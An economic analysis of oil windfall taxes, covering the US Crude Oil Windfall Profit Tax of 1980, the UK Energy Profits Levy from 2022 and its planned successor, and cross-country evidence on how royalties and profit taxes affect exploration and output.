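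Whether to compare the tax with price controls or with free prices depends on what Congress would have done without the tax. The controls were due to expire in 1981 unless Congress extended them. If it would have extended them, the tax was the condition for a reform that raised output. If it would have let them expire, the comparison with controls is valid for about a year and a half, and after that the tax only reduced output. Nobody can know which Congress would have done, but for a government that has no price controls to give up, free prices are the relevant comparison, and the rest of the evidence here uses it.

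### Revenue and repeal

The Joint Committee expected the tax to raise $393 billion between 1980 and 1990, but it raised $80 billion. Even in its best fiscal year, 1982, it raised $22.0 billion, compared with a forecast of $32.3 billion. In 1987 it raised $15 million, compared with a forecast of $52.5 billion.

The forecasters had expected the price of oil to keep rising, but Chung's figures show the average selling price of domestic oil falling from $33.09 in the second quarter of 1981 to $26.04 at the end of 1984. Inflation also pushed up the base prices, so the taxable gap between the two narrowed. By the end of 1985 companies had reported almost $78 billion of tax in total, according to Chung's *Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax, 1985*. The tax raised very little after that, because crude fell from about $30 in the autumn of 1985 to just over $10 the following summer, well below the base prices.

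The Treasury kept less than half of the $80 billion. The Congressional Research Service estimates that companies' deductions reduced income tax receipts by $36.7 billion. Another $5.5 billion came from oil in which the government had a share, and buyers subtracted that tax from what they paid the government. That left about $38 billion, compared with an expected $223 billion.

Congress meant the tax to be temporary. It would phase out over 33 months, starting when net revenue reached $227.3 billion or in January 1991 at the latest. By 1987 the tax was raising almost nothing but still required a great deal of paperwork. About a million producers were taxable, many of them landowners with a small share in a well, and some 18,000 operators had to work out which tier each property's oil belonged to. The Department of Energy's analysis of the tax, which urged repeal, included the industry's estimate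 that compliance cost it about $100 million a year.

Congress repealed the tax in August 1988 as part of a trade bill. Members were worried about rising imports and the state of the industry, which had lost about 130,000 jobs in the year to mid-1986, but the Congressional Research Service doubts that they would have voted for repeal if the tax had still been raising significant money. Oil was then selling for about $18 a barrel, below the Tier I base price of $19.54, so companies owed nothing before or after the vote. Little can therefore be learned about the tax's effect by comparing the industry before and after repeal.

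### How much oil the tax cost

The most widely quoted estimates of lost output come from the Congressional Research Service. It calculated how far the tax had lowered the average price producers kept, then multiplied this by each of three assumed elasticities. It chose these after surveying 20 studies and did not measure how producers responded to the tax.

| Assumed elasticity | Oil lost, 1980–86 (million barrels) | Share of US output | Oil lost in 1981 (million barrels) |
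|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 320 | 1.2% | 77 |
| 0.5 | 795 | 3.0% | 194 |
| 0.8 | 1,269 | 4.8% | 310 |

The same document's summary gives the loss as 1.2 to 8.0 per cent of output, or 320 to 1,269 million barrels. The barrel figures match the detailed estimates, but in those estimates 1,269 million barrels is 4.8 per cent of output, not 8.0. The 8.0 per cent figure is the loss in the middle case as a share of imports. The Tax Foundation, among others, repeats the mistaken range.

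A larger problem may be that the calculation understates how much the tax lowered the price. For 1981 the estimates imply an average reduction of about 10 per cent. In Chung's data, the tax that year was $25.9 billion on oil that sold for $92.7 billion, or 28 per cent. Spread over all US output, including exempt oil, the tax was roughly 19 per cent. The remaining difference seems to come from the formula in the document's appendix, which subtracts the income tax that companies saved through the deduction. As the Tier I example showed, the deduction does not change the proportion by which the tax lowers the price a company keeps. If the 19 per cent figure is right, the losses at each elasticity should be nearly twice as large as estimated.

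The elasticity matters just as much, and the Congressional Research Service had little evidence for choosing among its three values. *Taxes and US Oil Production* (Rao, 2018) measured it directly, using monthly records from California. The database covers about 140,000 onshore wells over 31 years, and the main estimates use the roughly 75,000 that could have produced oil between 1977 and 1985.

Her method relies on the odd boundaries between the tiers. Two wells could pump similar oil and sell it at the same price in the same month, yet owe very different amounts of tax because only one had been producing in 1978. The government also freed different types of oil from price controls at different times. Rao measured how each well's output changed when the price its owner kept, after taxes and controls, changed relative to the price for other wells. This removes the influence of anything that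 affected all wells at once, such as a change in companies' expectations of future oil prices. Earlier studies had used national totals, which cannot separate these influences from the effect of price, and most had found almost no response to price.

Rao's estimates of the elasticity range from 0.295 to 0.371, so a tax that lowers the price by 10 per cent would reduce output from existing wells by 3 to 4 per cent. In an earlier version of the study, Rao calculated that an extra dollar a barrel raised the average well's output of 476 barrels a month by about 9 barrels. The response came from wells with pumps, which owners can easily slow down. Output from wells that flowed under natural pressure did not change measurably.

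Few owners closed their wells. A 10 per cent fall in the after-tax price raised the share of closed wells by about one percentage point, even among wells that closed at some point during the period. The net income limitation may help explain this, since it stopped the tax from turning a profitable barrel into a loss.

Rao also checked whether companies had moved production from heavily taxed wells to lightly taxed ones nearby. If they had, the total output of each lease (a tract that one company operates, often with many wells) would have responded less to price than the output of its individual wells. The elasticity was slightly lower for leases (0.245) than for individual wells (0.295), but the difference was well within the margin of error. For leases with both Tier I and Tier III wells, where the incentive to shift production was greatest, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out some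 shifting.

The size of the response depends on which wells she compares. Among wells with oil of similar density the elasticity falls to 0.15, and among wells that already existed before 1980 it is 0.22. Californian oil is also unusually heavy and expensive to extract, which may make its producers more sensitive to tax than producers elsewhere. An elasticity of 0.3 may therefore be somewhat high for the country as a whole. With that elasticity and the 28 per cent tax share from Chung's data, the tax would have reduced US output by about 210 million barrels in 1981, or close to 6 per cent. By 1984 the tax had fallen to 13 per cent of the price of taxed oil, and the loss would have been about half as large.

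### Why a temporary tax has a larger effect on output

Rao regards her estimates as an upper bound on how much producers would respond to a permanent tax. A company can avoid a temporary tax on its oil by leaving the oil in the ground until the tax expires. Waiting would not avoid a permanent tax at a constant rate, because the same rate would apply next year.

In an appendix to the published study, Rao models a well that would last 40 years without tax. Under a 15 per cent tax that lasts five years, the owner cuts output sharply, then pumps slightly more than originally planned after the tax ends, and the well lasts a few months longer. Much of the lost output in such a case is only postponed, though the delay has a cost. In *Taxation and the Extraction of Exhaustible Resources*, Rao (2010) calculated that a temporary 15 per cent tax on Californian producers would cost them between $1.13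 and $1.66 for every dollar it raised.

Some evidence suggests that producers never made up all the output lost under the tax. Among about 5,300 wells that had never been stripper wells, Rao found that a 1 per cent tax between 1977 and 1985 reduced total output over the 30 years to 2007 by about 0.33 per cent. She rightly calls this result suggestive, since it compares different wells instead of following each well over time. The same comparison across all wells associates higher taxes with higher output, probably because the government taxed expensive oil more lightly.

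A permanent tax would probably close more wells than the 1980 tax did, so the 1980 effect on closures is a lower bound. An owner who expects a tax to end has a reason to keep a poor well open, because reopening a closed one is costly and some of its oil may be lost for good.

None of these estimates covers new drilling. Rao's sample includes wells only once companies have completed them, so it omits wells that companies decided not to drill. For new wells, her data cover only how fast the owners chose to pump. She expects taxes to delay or reduce exploration but does not try to measure the effect.

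### Drilling during the 1980s

The drilling counts below come from three U.S. Energy Information Administration tables: *Crude Oil and Natural Gas Rotary Rigs in Operation, Selected Years, 1949-2011*; *Crude Oil and Natural Gas Exploratory and Development Wells, Selected Years, 1949-2010*; and *Crude Oil and Natural Gas Exploratory Wells, Selected Years, 1949-2010*. The exploratory well counts include gas wells and dry holes. The last column shows the windfall tax that producers reported for each calendar year.

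| Year | Rigs in operation | Successful oil wells | Exploratory wells | Windfall tax ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 2,177 | 20,851 | 10,665 | none |
| 1980 | 2,909 | 32,959 | 12,957 | 9.9 |
| 1981 | 3,970 | 43,887 | 17,573 | 25.9 |
| 1982 | 3,105 | 39,459 | 15,877 | 16.8 |
| 1983 | 2,232 | 37,366 | 13,841 | 10.7 |
| 1984 | 2,428 | 42,906 | 15,058 | 8.9 |
| 1985 | 1,980 | 35,261 | 11,834 | about 6 |
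| 1986 | 964 | 19,213 | 7,448 | almost none |

A high oil price increased both drilling and the tax, and the fall in price reduced both. Drilling therefore boomed when the tax was heaviest and collapsed when the tax had almost disappeared, but this is not evidence that the tax encouraged drilling. Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA completes corrections to drilling estimates series* also attributes the pattern to the price of oil. It explains that older accounts of the period can be misleading because companies reported many wells late. The original counts showed drilling still rising in 1982, a year after it had peaked.

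Decontrol accounts for part of the boom. The government freed newly discovered oil from price controls in June 1979, nine months before the tax began. A company that found oil under the old rules could sell it for $13.06. In 1980 it could keep about $27.62 after the tax, more than twice as much. Without the tax it would have kept $32.37, so the tax lowered the price it received by about 15 per cent. Estimates of the elasticity of new discoveries in the studies Levy drew on ranged from 0.3 to 0.8, which implies that the tax reduced discoveries by roughly 4 to 12 per cent. An effect of that size would be hard to detect when the number of successful oil wells doubled in two years.

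The tax on new oil then shrank much faster than the tax on old oil. In the last quarter of 1984, Chung's data imply a tax of about 36 cents a barrel on newly discovered oil, against $6.67 on Tier I oil at the full rate. By the third quarter of 1985, according to the IRS, Tier III oil as a whole was selling for less than its base price. Exploration and drilling spending had already fallen a long way by then, and a shrinking tax is a poor explanation for either decline. The number of exploratory wells drilled to find new fields fell from 9,151 in 1981 to 6,057 in 1983, fewer than in 1979, according to the Independent Petroleum Association of America (IPAA). Spending on drilling fell from $40 billion in 1982 to less than $27 billion in 1984, in estimates by Bankers Trust that Chung cites, while the industry's windfall tax bill fell by nearly half.

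New oil also made up a growing share of output. Tier III rose from 16 per cent of the oil on tax returns in mid-1981 to 29 per cent two years later. The IRS noted that newly discovered oil had grown most consistently. The low tax rate may have helped, but the share would have risen anyway as old fields declined and new ones opened.

If the tax strongly deterred drilling, the effect should have been greatest for new wells on older properties. Onshore oil counted as newly discovered only if it came from a property developed after 1978, so a company that drilled another well on an older property could still owe 70 per cent. The counts do not separate old properties from new ones, but the number of successful non-exploratory oil wells fell by only 1 per cent, from 41,236 in 1981 to 40,697 in 1984. Exploratory drilling fell by 14 per cent over the same period.

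One possible reason is that the tax cushioned old fields against the falling price. At the end of 1984, the average Tier I barrel taxed at 70 per cent sold for $27.78, and its producer kept $21.11 after the windfall tax. The producer in the 1980 example kept only $18.68, even though the market price was $4.59 higher, but inflation had eroded the difference by 1984. Producers of new oil paid little tax, so they bore nearly the whole fall in price.

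Opponents also argued that the tax took money companies would have spent on exploration. *Windfall profit tax* (1981), a conference paper, compared its forecast of $25 billion in tax that year with the large oil companies' budgets, as a guide to how much oil they might otherwise have found. The comparison exaggerates the loss by treating every dollar of tax as a dollar less for exploration. Companies recovered almost half of the tax through their deductions and, as the Ways and Means Committee had complained, were already spending some of their revenue outside the oil industry. The argument is still partly right, because American evidence on bonus depreciation shows that companies short of cash invest more when their tax bill falls, and small producers may have been short of cash. Under continued price controls, though, they would have had even less cash.

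The Department of Energy's analysis claimed that the tax was deterring investment even after 1986, when companies owed almost nothing. This is possible in principle, since a company may drill in the hope that prices will recover, and the tax would have taken part of the gain. For a well in an old field, the potential tax was substantial. At 1988 base prices, the Tier I tax would have been about $7.30 a barrel if oil had recovered to $30. For newly discovered oil, the average base price had reached $27.56 in late 1984 and was still rising, so the tax on a $30 barrel would have been 55 cents at most. Even that tax would have begun to phase out in 1991, about when a field discovered in 1988 might have started to produce.

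## The UK Energy Profits Levy of 2022

The UK government announced the Energy Profits Levy on 26 May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Unlike the American tax of 1980, it is a tax on profit. For its first two and a half years, it came with such large deductions for investment that some companies had more reason to invest than before. Governments have raised the rate twice, removed the main extra deduction and moved the end date from 2025 to 2030. Exploration has stopped and investment is falling, but so much else changed in the same years that it is hard to tell how much of this the levy caused.

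### Three rates in thirty months

Before the levy, companies producing oil and gas in UK waters paid ring fence corporation tax at 30 per cent and a supplementary charge at 10 per cent on their profits. The "ring fence" stops companies from reducing these profits with losses from other businesses. The levy added 25 per cent, bringing the total to 65 per cent.

Boris Johnson's Conservative government said it would phase the levy out if prices returned to normal, and by the end of 2025 at the latest. Under Rishi Sunak, the Conservatives raised the rate to 35 per cent from January 2023 and extended the levy to March 2028. In March 2024 they announced a further one-year extension, which does not seem to have become law before the July election, according to *The Conservatives* (2026), a fact check by the British charity Full Fact. Keir Starmer's Labour government then raised the rate to 38 per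 cent from November 2024 and extended the levy to March 2030.

| | Levy rate | Total rate | Extra deduction under the levy | Tax saved per £100 invested | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the levy | none | 40% | none | £46.25 | |
| From May 2022 | 25% | 65% | 80% | £91.25 | December 2025 |
| From January 2023 | 35% | 75% | 29% | £91.40 | March 2028 |
| From November 2024 | 38% | 78% | none | £84.25 | March 2030 |

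The levy can also end early under the Energy Security Investment Mechanism, a price floor that the Conservatives added in 2023. The levy stops permanently if oil and gas both average less than set prices for two consecutive quarters. For 2024–25 those prices were $74.21 a barrel and 57p a therm, according to OGV Energy's trade article *Govts new Oil and Gas Price Mechanism finally matches its intent*. Oil later fell below its floor but gas did not, so oil producers kept paying a windfall tax when oil was no longer expensive. According to the article, the rule's designers had assumed the two prices would move together.

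The floor makes the levy's end date depend on market prices. In March 2026 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official fiscal forecaster, expected the levy to end in September 2027. After that year's price rise, the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) put the date at September 2029. Between the spring and the autumn, the tax rate a company could expect to pay on profit from gas sold in 2028 rose from 40 to 78 per cent.

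### What the reliefs were worth

In May 2022, a company that invested £100 could deduct the full cost at once for ring fence corporation tax, which saved it £30. For the supplementary charge it could deduct £162.50, which saved another £16.25. For the levy it could deduct £180, the cost plus an investment allowance of 80 per cent, which saved £45. The total saving was £91.25, in line with the government's figure of 91p in the pound, so the company bore only £8.75 of the cost.

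Sunak's government cut the investment allowance to 29 per cent when it raised the rate to 35 per cent. The levy then saved the company 35 per cent of £129, or £45.15, almost the same as before. Labour abolished this allowance but kept the immediate deduction of the full cost. The saving under the levy fell to £38 and the total saving to £84.25.

These figures are the most a company could save, because it needed enough taxable profit to use the deductions, and £6.25 of the relief from the supplementary charge came only once the field had income. Companies also cannot deduct interest or the cost of dismantling old platforms and wells from the profits on which they pay the levy. The regulator, the North Sea Transition Authority (NSTA), expects the remaining dismantling to cost the industry £43.4 billion, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Government plans to fast-track new North Sea tiebacks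 before legislation passed* (2026). A company doing much of this work while the levy lasts pays tax on more than its true profit.

The levy treated spending to cut platforms' emissions more generously. This spending kept the 80 per cent allowance in 2023, so the tax saving was £109.25 per £100 spent. Labour reduced the allowance to 66 per cent, but at the higher levy rate the saving was still £109.33. A company with enough profit could therefore make money on such a project even if the project earned no revenue.

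### Companies with and without taxable profits

The same tax could make a project much more attractive to one company and no more attractive to another. The table shows the net present value, in pounds, of the earlier example under each version of the UK rules. The project costs 100 and brings in 115 a year later, investors require a 10 per cent return, and the tax rates are assumed to stay the same for both years.

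| | Cost borne by a company with other taxable profits | Income it keeps | Its net present value | Net present value for a company with no other income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | 53.75 | 69.00 | +9.0 | +3.2 |
| May 2022 rules | 8.75 | 40.25 | +27.8 | +3.2 |
| January 2023 rules | 8.60 | 28.75 | +17.5 | +3.2 |
| November 2024 rules | 15.75 | 25.30 | +7.3 | −2.0 |

The company with profits elsewhere gained from the early levy because the levy, though it took a larger share of the income, paid for an even larger share of the cost. The project would be worth £4.5 without any tax, and the 2022 rules made it worth about six times as much to that company.

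A company with no other income has to wait to use its deductions. The example includes the 10 per cent a year that the older taxes add to unused deductions, and assumes that the levy adds no such interest. Under the 2022 rules, the company can deduct £180 from its £115 of income, so it owes no levy and is as well off as before. It benefits from the leftover deductions only if it earns more income before the levy ends. Under the November 2024 rules, it can deduct only £100, so it pays £5.70 of levy on the other £15, and the project is no longer worth doing.

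Companies cannot use past losses under the older taxes to reduce the levy, as the OBR notes, so a company with such losses can owe the levy in a year when it owes no corporation tax. Investing £100 then saves it at most £38 immediately, instead of £84.25.

A company with losses it can't use can merge with one that has profits, and several have done so since 2024. The OBR estimates that recent mergers will let companies use £2.7 billion more of their old losses between 2026 and 2031, costing the Treasury £1.3 billion. The companies may have merged for other reasons, but the figures suggest roughly how much relief had been going unused.

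The results are less favourable for a project with a lot of economic rent. With no levy, a project that brought in £210 instead of £115 would be worth £60.8 to the company with other profits. It would be worth £58.1 under the 2022 rules and £26.3 under those of November 2024. The early levy therefore only slightly reduced the value of even very profitable projects, while the present one takes more than half of it. These projects are still worth doing, but a company that could use the same engineers in another country may prefer to do that.

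### Why the allowance mattered more than the rate

Economists at the University of Aberdeen modelled the changes and found that cutting allowances would matter more than raising the rate. The same is true of the £115 project, which under the January 2023 rules was worth £17.5 to a company with other profits. If Labour had raised the rate from 35 to 38 per cent and kept the allowance, the project's value would have risen slightly, to £18.3, because each deduction would have saved more tax. Abolishing the allowance and leaving the rate alone would have cut the value to £7.4.

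The rate matters more for projects with higher returns. But on the same assumptions, the three-point rise would cost the company more than losing the allowance only if the project brought in more than five times what it cost.

Delaying the levy's deductions by a year, without interest, would cut the project's value under the present rules from £7.3 to £3.8. If companies could not claim the deductions until after the levy ended, they would lose the £38 altogether.

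For fields already developed, the tax rate was nearly all that mattered. A company that invested £100 just before May 2022 had saved £46.25 in tax, but then paid 65 per cent on its income instead of 40. The £115 project would have gone from a gain of £9.0 to a loss of £17.2.

### Drilling, investment and output

Wood Mackenzie, an industry consultancy whose clients include oil companies, counted no exploration wells in UK waters in 2025. It forecast that investment would fall 43 per cent, from £4.4 billion to about £2.5 billion in 2026.

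Both series were falling long before the levy. Companies invested about £15 billion in 2014. The collapse in the oil price that began that year cut investment by more than half within three years, and in 2020, during the pandemic, it was roughly £4 billion. Companies drilled about a dozen exploration wells a year in the mid-2010s and fewer than ten in 2018.

Activity then recovered in 2023, the first full year of the levy and the year the total rate reached 75 per cent. Two of the largest recent projects also went ahead under the early rules. Shell committed to the Jackdaw gas field in July 2022, two months after the government announced the levy, and Equinor and Ithaca committed to the Rosebank oil field in September 2023. These decisions are evidence against the idea that a 75 per cent rate was enough to stop investment, but they don't prove that the reliefs worked, since prices were high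 and companies had postponed work during the pandemic.

Oil output fell from about 52 million tonnes in 2019 to 41 million in 2021, the last full year before the levy. It was 38 million tonnes in 2022, 34 million in 2023 and 31 million in 2024. Output therefore fell by about 11 per cent a year from 2019 to 2021 and 9 per cent a year from 2021 to 2024. The comparison is biased in the levy's favour, because companies shut down some fields in 2021 for maintenance postponed from 2020, which lowered that year's output. But there is no sign that the decline became faster after the levy.

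New fields usually take several years to develop, so most of the oil and gas produced in 2024 resulted from investment decisions companies made before the levy existed. If Labour's changes have deterred investment, most of the loss in output would occur in the late 2020s and 2030s.

### What else changed

Opponents of the levy sometimes blame policy for the whole decline. Harriet Cross, a Conservative MP, told the House of Commons in December 2025 that expected oil and gas revenue had fallen by £6.2 billion and that gas production would drop by 55 per cent and oil production by 33 per cent over the forecast period. "None of that is to do with the size of the basin," she said (Parallel Parliament, *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts*, 2025).

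Both of her claims conflict with the OBR's figures. Production has declined since the early 2000s, under governments of both parties and various tax rates. A key reason for the lower forecast of offshore corporation tax that November was the wave of mergers, which had let companies use more of their old losses. That part of the lost revenue was unrelated to how much oil and gas they would produce.

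The age of the basin also limits how much new fields could add to output in the next few years. The OBR expects output to fall by around 10 per cent a year from 2027 to 2031, or by around 14 per cent a year if no new fields produce anything. After five years, output would be down by 41 per cent in the first case and 53 per cent in the second. If the levy stopped every new field, output in 2031 would therefore be lower by about 12 per cent of today's level. Tax could still speed up the decline of existing fields, where companies must keep drilling to maintain output, and the 10 per cent figure may already include some of that effect.

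Oil prices also fell, with Brent averaging about $100 a barrel in 2022 and $69 in 2025. If a barrel costs $40 to produce, a company taxed at 75 per cent keeps $15 of profit when oil sells for $100 and $7.25 when it sells for $69. Raising the tax rate to 78 per cent reduces the $7.25 to $6.38. The lower price accounts for about nine-tenths of the total fall in profit. This calculation covers only income from existing wells, so it leaves out the allowance for new wells that Labour removed.

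The price rise of 2026 may not reverse the fall in investment, because a field that begins producing in 2029 would miss the high prices if market expectations are right. When the OBR made its forecast, markets expected oil to drop from $95 a barrel in the second quarter to just above $70 by late 2028, and gas from about 150p a therm to about 70p.

Companies drilled no exploration wells in 2025, but this is weak evidence about the levy's effect because exploration depends heavily on licensing. Labour won the 2024 election on a promise to issue no new licences to explore. Companies can still drill in areas they already hold, but they can't replace those areas as they use them up, and they may doubt that the government would let them develop what they find. Tax relief covers most of the cost of drilling for companies with profits, so the levy seems less likely to have stopped exploration entirely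 than the licensing policy, which targets exploration directly.

The courts delayed projects already under way. In the Finch case of June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that environmental assessments must consider the effects of burning the oil and gas as well as extracting it. Legal challenges then held up Jackdaw and Rosebank. The government allowed production at Jackdaw on 21 October 2026, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Jackdaw gas field gets green light* (2026) said gas could flow by the end of the month. The company had evidently built nearly everything it needed and was waiting for permission. The department expects the field to raise UK gas production by about 6 per cent at its peak.

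The Finch ruling, the change of government, the end of new licences and the loss of the investment allowance all came between June and November 2024, while prices were falling. Comparing the years before and after cannot separate their effects.

The levy's current incentives make the drop in investment harder to explain. A company with enough taxable profit that invests £100 in 2026 bears £15.75 of the cost and keeps 60 per cent of any income that arrives after the levy ends. Before 2022 it bore £53.75 and kept the same 60 per cent, so on paper the present terms are better. Some companies lack the profits to benefit, and others may doubt the end date after three announced extensions. Others may have both the profits and the confidence but lack permission to develop a field. If the levy is deterring companies with large profits, distrust of the end date is a more likely reason than the current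 rates and reliefs.

### Modelled effects and measured ones

The Aberdeen results come from models of how tax changes the value of projects. These models can show which companies gain or lose and by how much, but not how many projects companies cancelled. The OBR's revenue forecasts also use a model of the North Sea built by HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. The well counts and the figures for past spending and output are measurements, but they reflect the combined effect of the tax and everything else that happened.

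To isolate the levy's effect, a researcher would need a group of similar investments that faced a different tax. Rao had one for the American tax of 1980, because wells with similar oil owed different amounts. The levy charges all producers in UK waters the same rate, so UK waters provide no such group. Norwegian fields are an obvious alternative, but Norway's geology, taxes and licensing policy all differ from Britain's.

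Two comparisons within the UK look more promising. The first is between companies with and without taxable profits, which Zwick and Mahon also compared in the United States. In November 2024, companies with taxable profits lost £7.15 of relief per £100 invested, while those without lost deductions they might never have used, so a researcher could compare how the two groups changed their plans. The second is between ordinary investment, which lost its allowance, and spending on cutting emissions, which kept a large one. Neither comparison would fully isolate the effect of the change, because the North Sea has few companies and because licensing and the courts affected ordinary projects more. No published study appears to have tried either, and there is no credible measured estimate of how much investment the levy has deterred.

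### The industry's case and the Treasury's

Offshore Energies UK (OEUK), the industry's trade association, wanted the government to replace the levy in 2026. When the November 2025 Budget kept it, OEUK said the decision would cost tens of thousands of jobs and "cripple investment". *Government Budget delivers bitter blow to UK's energy workers and industry* (OEUK, 2025) says the association's 450 member companies support the livelihoods of more than 200,000 people, including many at contractors that also work on wind and hydrogen projects.

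The forecast of job losses comes from an interested party, but the argument behind it is stronger against the present rules than against those of 2022. The levy no longer has the allowance that offset its rate, and it still charged 38 per cent in 2025, when the oil price had fallen below the levy's price floor. Workers and equipment may also move abroad permanently, in which case a tax that would otherwise only delay projects could lead companies to cancel them.

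The Treasury's case rests on revenue and predictability. The levy raised £2.6 billion in 2025–26, 10 per cent less than the year before, according to The Chemical Engineer. In March 2026 the OBR expected it to raise only £2.5 billion in total from 2026–27 to 2030–31, but by October the war had lifted the expected total to £9 billion. Ministers would have given up much of that gain if they had replaced the levy early.

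Ministers also argued that a fixed end date would let companies plan. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, told MPs that the government had "provided certainty" by announcing when the levy would end, according to *Government publishes full details of post EPL North sea tax regime*, a report from the Aberdeen area's chamber of commerce (AGCC). That promise is harder to believe because the levy's earlier end dates were not kept, and the price floor makes even the current one uncertain.

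### The Burnham government and the next tax

Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, had said he was "open-minded" about new North Sea licences. By the start of October, energy executives had seen little beyond friendly words and an early ministerial visit to Aberdeen, according to *Burnham's North Sea 'pragmatism' vow leaves industry hopeful* (Lyon, 2026).

Within weeks, the government approved Jackdaw and set up an Energy Wealth Fund to invest North Sea tax revenue in low-carbon energy, starting with £2 billion. It also asked regulators to fast-track urgent small developments that connect to existing platforms. But it kept the ban on new exploration licences, and Enerdata's *The UK moves to legally ban new North Sea oil and gas licences* describes a bill, announced by early November, to remove the regulator's power to issue them.

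The Budget of 28 October left the levy in place. Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026) notes that the accompanying forecast assumed approval of Rosebank, which ministers had not yet decided on. The forecast also assumed future discoveries. *Healey's Budget prices in wave of fresh North Sea drilling* (Lyon, 2026) reports that the new projects would together produce more than a billion barrels of oil and gas.

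The levy's permanent successor, originally called the Oil and Gas Price Mechanism, is now called the Oil and Gas Revenue Levy, according to KPMG's *Draft legislation published for oil and gas revenue levy*. The Starmer government published a draft law on 13 July 2026, a week before Burnham took office, for inclusion in the Finance Bill 2026–27. The new tax would start the day after the current levy ends, on 1 April 2030 or earlier if the price floor takes effect (HMRC, 2026).

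The Oil and Gas Price Mechanism would take 35 per cent of any part of the selling price above a threshold. For 2026–27 the thresholds would be $90 a barrel for oil and 90p a therm for gas, according to LexisNexis' *Oil and gas taxation*, and they would rise with consumer prices. The tax would apply to the price a company actually receives, so a company that had agreed in advance to sell at $80 would owe nothing even if the market reached $120. The government's *Oil and Gas Price Mechanism Summary of Responses* presents this as a balance between taxing "genuine windfall gains" and keeping an ageing basin competitive.

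For most companies the new tax would be much lower. On a barrel that costs $40 to produce and sells for $70, the current levy takes $11.40 and the new one would take nothing. At a price of $100, the current levy takes $22.80 and the new one would take $3.50. At the prices markets expected in October 2026, the new tax would raise little or nothing in its first years.

The tax saved per £100 invested would fall from £84.25 back to £46.25, since the new tax has no deductions. At prices below the threshold, a company with other profits would therefore gain only a little on a marginal project, with the £115 project worth £9.0 to it instead of £7.3. The change would matter more to any company with a very profitable field, and to a company with no other income, for which the £115 project would go from a loss of £2.0 to a gain of £3.2.

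The new tax would also apply regardless of costs. If oil sold for $100 and cost $97 to produce, a company would owe $3.50 on a profit of $3. Few companies would plan a field with such high costs, but costs could rise that high in a field near the end of its life.

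## Taxes on output and taxes on profit compared across countries

Producers in UK waters all pay the same levy rate, but companies that explore in several countries face different taxes, so economists can compare what the same company does in each place. Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues (2022) did this for almost the entire world oil industry in *Quantifying supply-side climate policies*. They wanted to know whether taxing oil producers would reduce carbon emissions, but their estimates are useful for judging any tax on oil. They have since revised the estimates in a 2026 manuscript at the *Review of Economic Studies*.

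### The same company under different taxes

The data come from Rystad Energy, a consultancy, and cover 49,023 fields, licences and discoveries from 2000 to 2019 in 84 countries that together produce 98 per cent of the world's oil. They show each company's exploration spending and oil production by place and year. The economists combined these data with tax guides from the accounting firm EY, in which they found 54 increases and 30 cuts in production-based taxes. The average change was just over 5 percentage points.

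Suppose a company explores in two countries and one of them raises its royalty. If its exploration spending then falls by 20 per cent in that country and by 5 per cent in the other, the economists attribute the difference of 15 percentage points to the tax. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influences the company everywhere, such as its view of future oil prices. The economists also adjust for lasting differences between countries and for trends within each continent.

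The table shows the estimated effect of one more percentage point of tax. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Production-based taxes, 2026 version | Production-based taxes, 2022 version | Profit-based taxes, 2022 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration spending | −2.6% (−3.8 to −1.3) | −3.0% (−4.2 to −1.8) | −0.9% (−1.8 to −0.1) |
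| Oil discovered | −4.3% (−6.7 to −1.9) | −4.4% (−8.0 to −0.4) | +0.1% (−1.1 to +1.4) |
| Oil produced | −0.1% (−1.5 to +1.2) | −0.1% (−1.2 to +1.1) | +0.2% (−0.7 to +1.1) |

Raising royalties by 5 percentage points would reduce exploration by about 12 per cent, on the 2026 figures. The effect grows over time because companies need years to obtain licences, survey the rock and prepare to drill. Each percentage point reduces exploration by 2.2 per cent in the first five years and by about 4 per cent after that. A 1 per cent fall in the after-tax price reduces exploration by about 2 per cent.

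Ahlvik and colleagues conclude that taxes don't affect output from existing conventional fields. Rao found that output from Californian wells did respond, with an elasticity of about 0.3. The two results are compatible because Ahlvik and colleagues' global estimate of the same elasticity is 0.11, with a margin of error of about 1 in either direction. For shale and other unconventional oil, an extra percentage point of tax reduced output from existing fields by about 6 per cent. That estimate uses only 863 observations, however, and a method that also counts fields producing nothing shows no clear effect.

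A royalty that deters exploration eventually reduces its own revenue. If each percentage point of royalty reduces discoveries by the same proportion, long-run revenue is proportional to r × e^(−0.044r), where r is the royalty in per cent. Revenue is highest when r is 1 ÷ 0.044, or about 23 per cent, close to the world average of 21 per cent. Given the margin of error in the discovery estimate, however, the rate that raises the most revenue could be anywhere from about 14 to 53 per cent.

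### What could bias the estimates

If a company responds to a tax by moving its rigs to another country, exploration falls in one country and rises in the other, so comparing the two exaggerates the loss of exploration. Ahlvik and colleagues checked whether companies explored more in a country when their taxes elsewhere went up. They found no evidence that they did, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest shift.

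A tax can also shift oil production abroad even if no company moves its rigs, because lower output in the countries that impose it raises the world price and encourages drilling elsewhere. In the economists' model, if all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, raised their royalty rates by 20 percentage points, extra production elsewhere would offset 47 to 73 per cent of the reduction in their output by 2100.

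Governments might set royalties in response to exploration, raising them during a boom or cutting them to revive a declining industry. Before countries changed their taxes, however, exploration there followed a similar trend to exploration elsewhere, which is evidence against this. The result also holds for small companies, private companies and companies with no existing production in the country, all of which probably have less influence over tax policy. But a government that turns against its oil industry may raise the royalty and restrict licences in the same year. The study can't separate the effects of the two, and earlier trends would not reveal the problem.

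The result for discoveries is weaker evidence than it looks. Rystad records how much oil each field turned out to hold, but not when companies found each part of it. The economists therefore spread each discovery over the years in proportion to exploration spending, so discoveries and spending move together partly because of how discoveries were calculated.

The size of the effect depends on the method too. Including the years in which a company did no exploration reduces the average effect from 2.6 to 1.5 per cent per percentage point, and the lower estimate is only weakly significant. After the fifth year, though, this method gives an effect of about 5 per cent. The evidence that production-based taxes reduce exploration is strong, but the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

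### Whether profit taxes have no effect

There is much less evidence on profit-based taxes. It comes only from the 2022 version of the study by Ahlvik and colleagues, which used 27 tax increases and 19 cuts. They describe the effect on exploration as small and only weakly significant, and the confidence interval just excludes zero.

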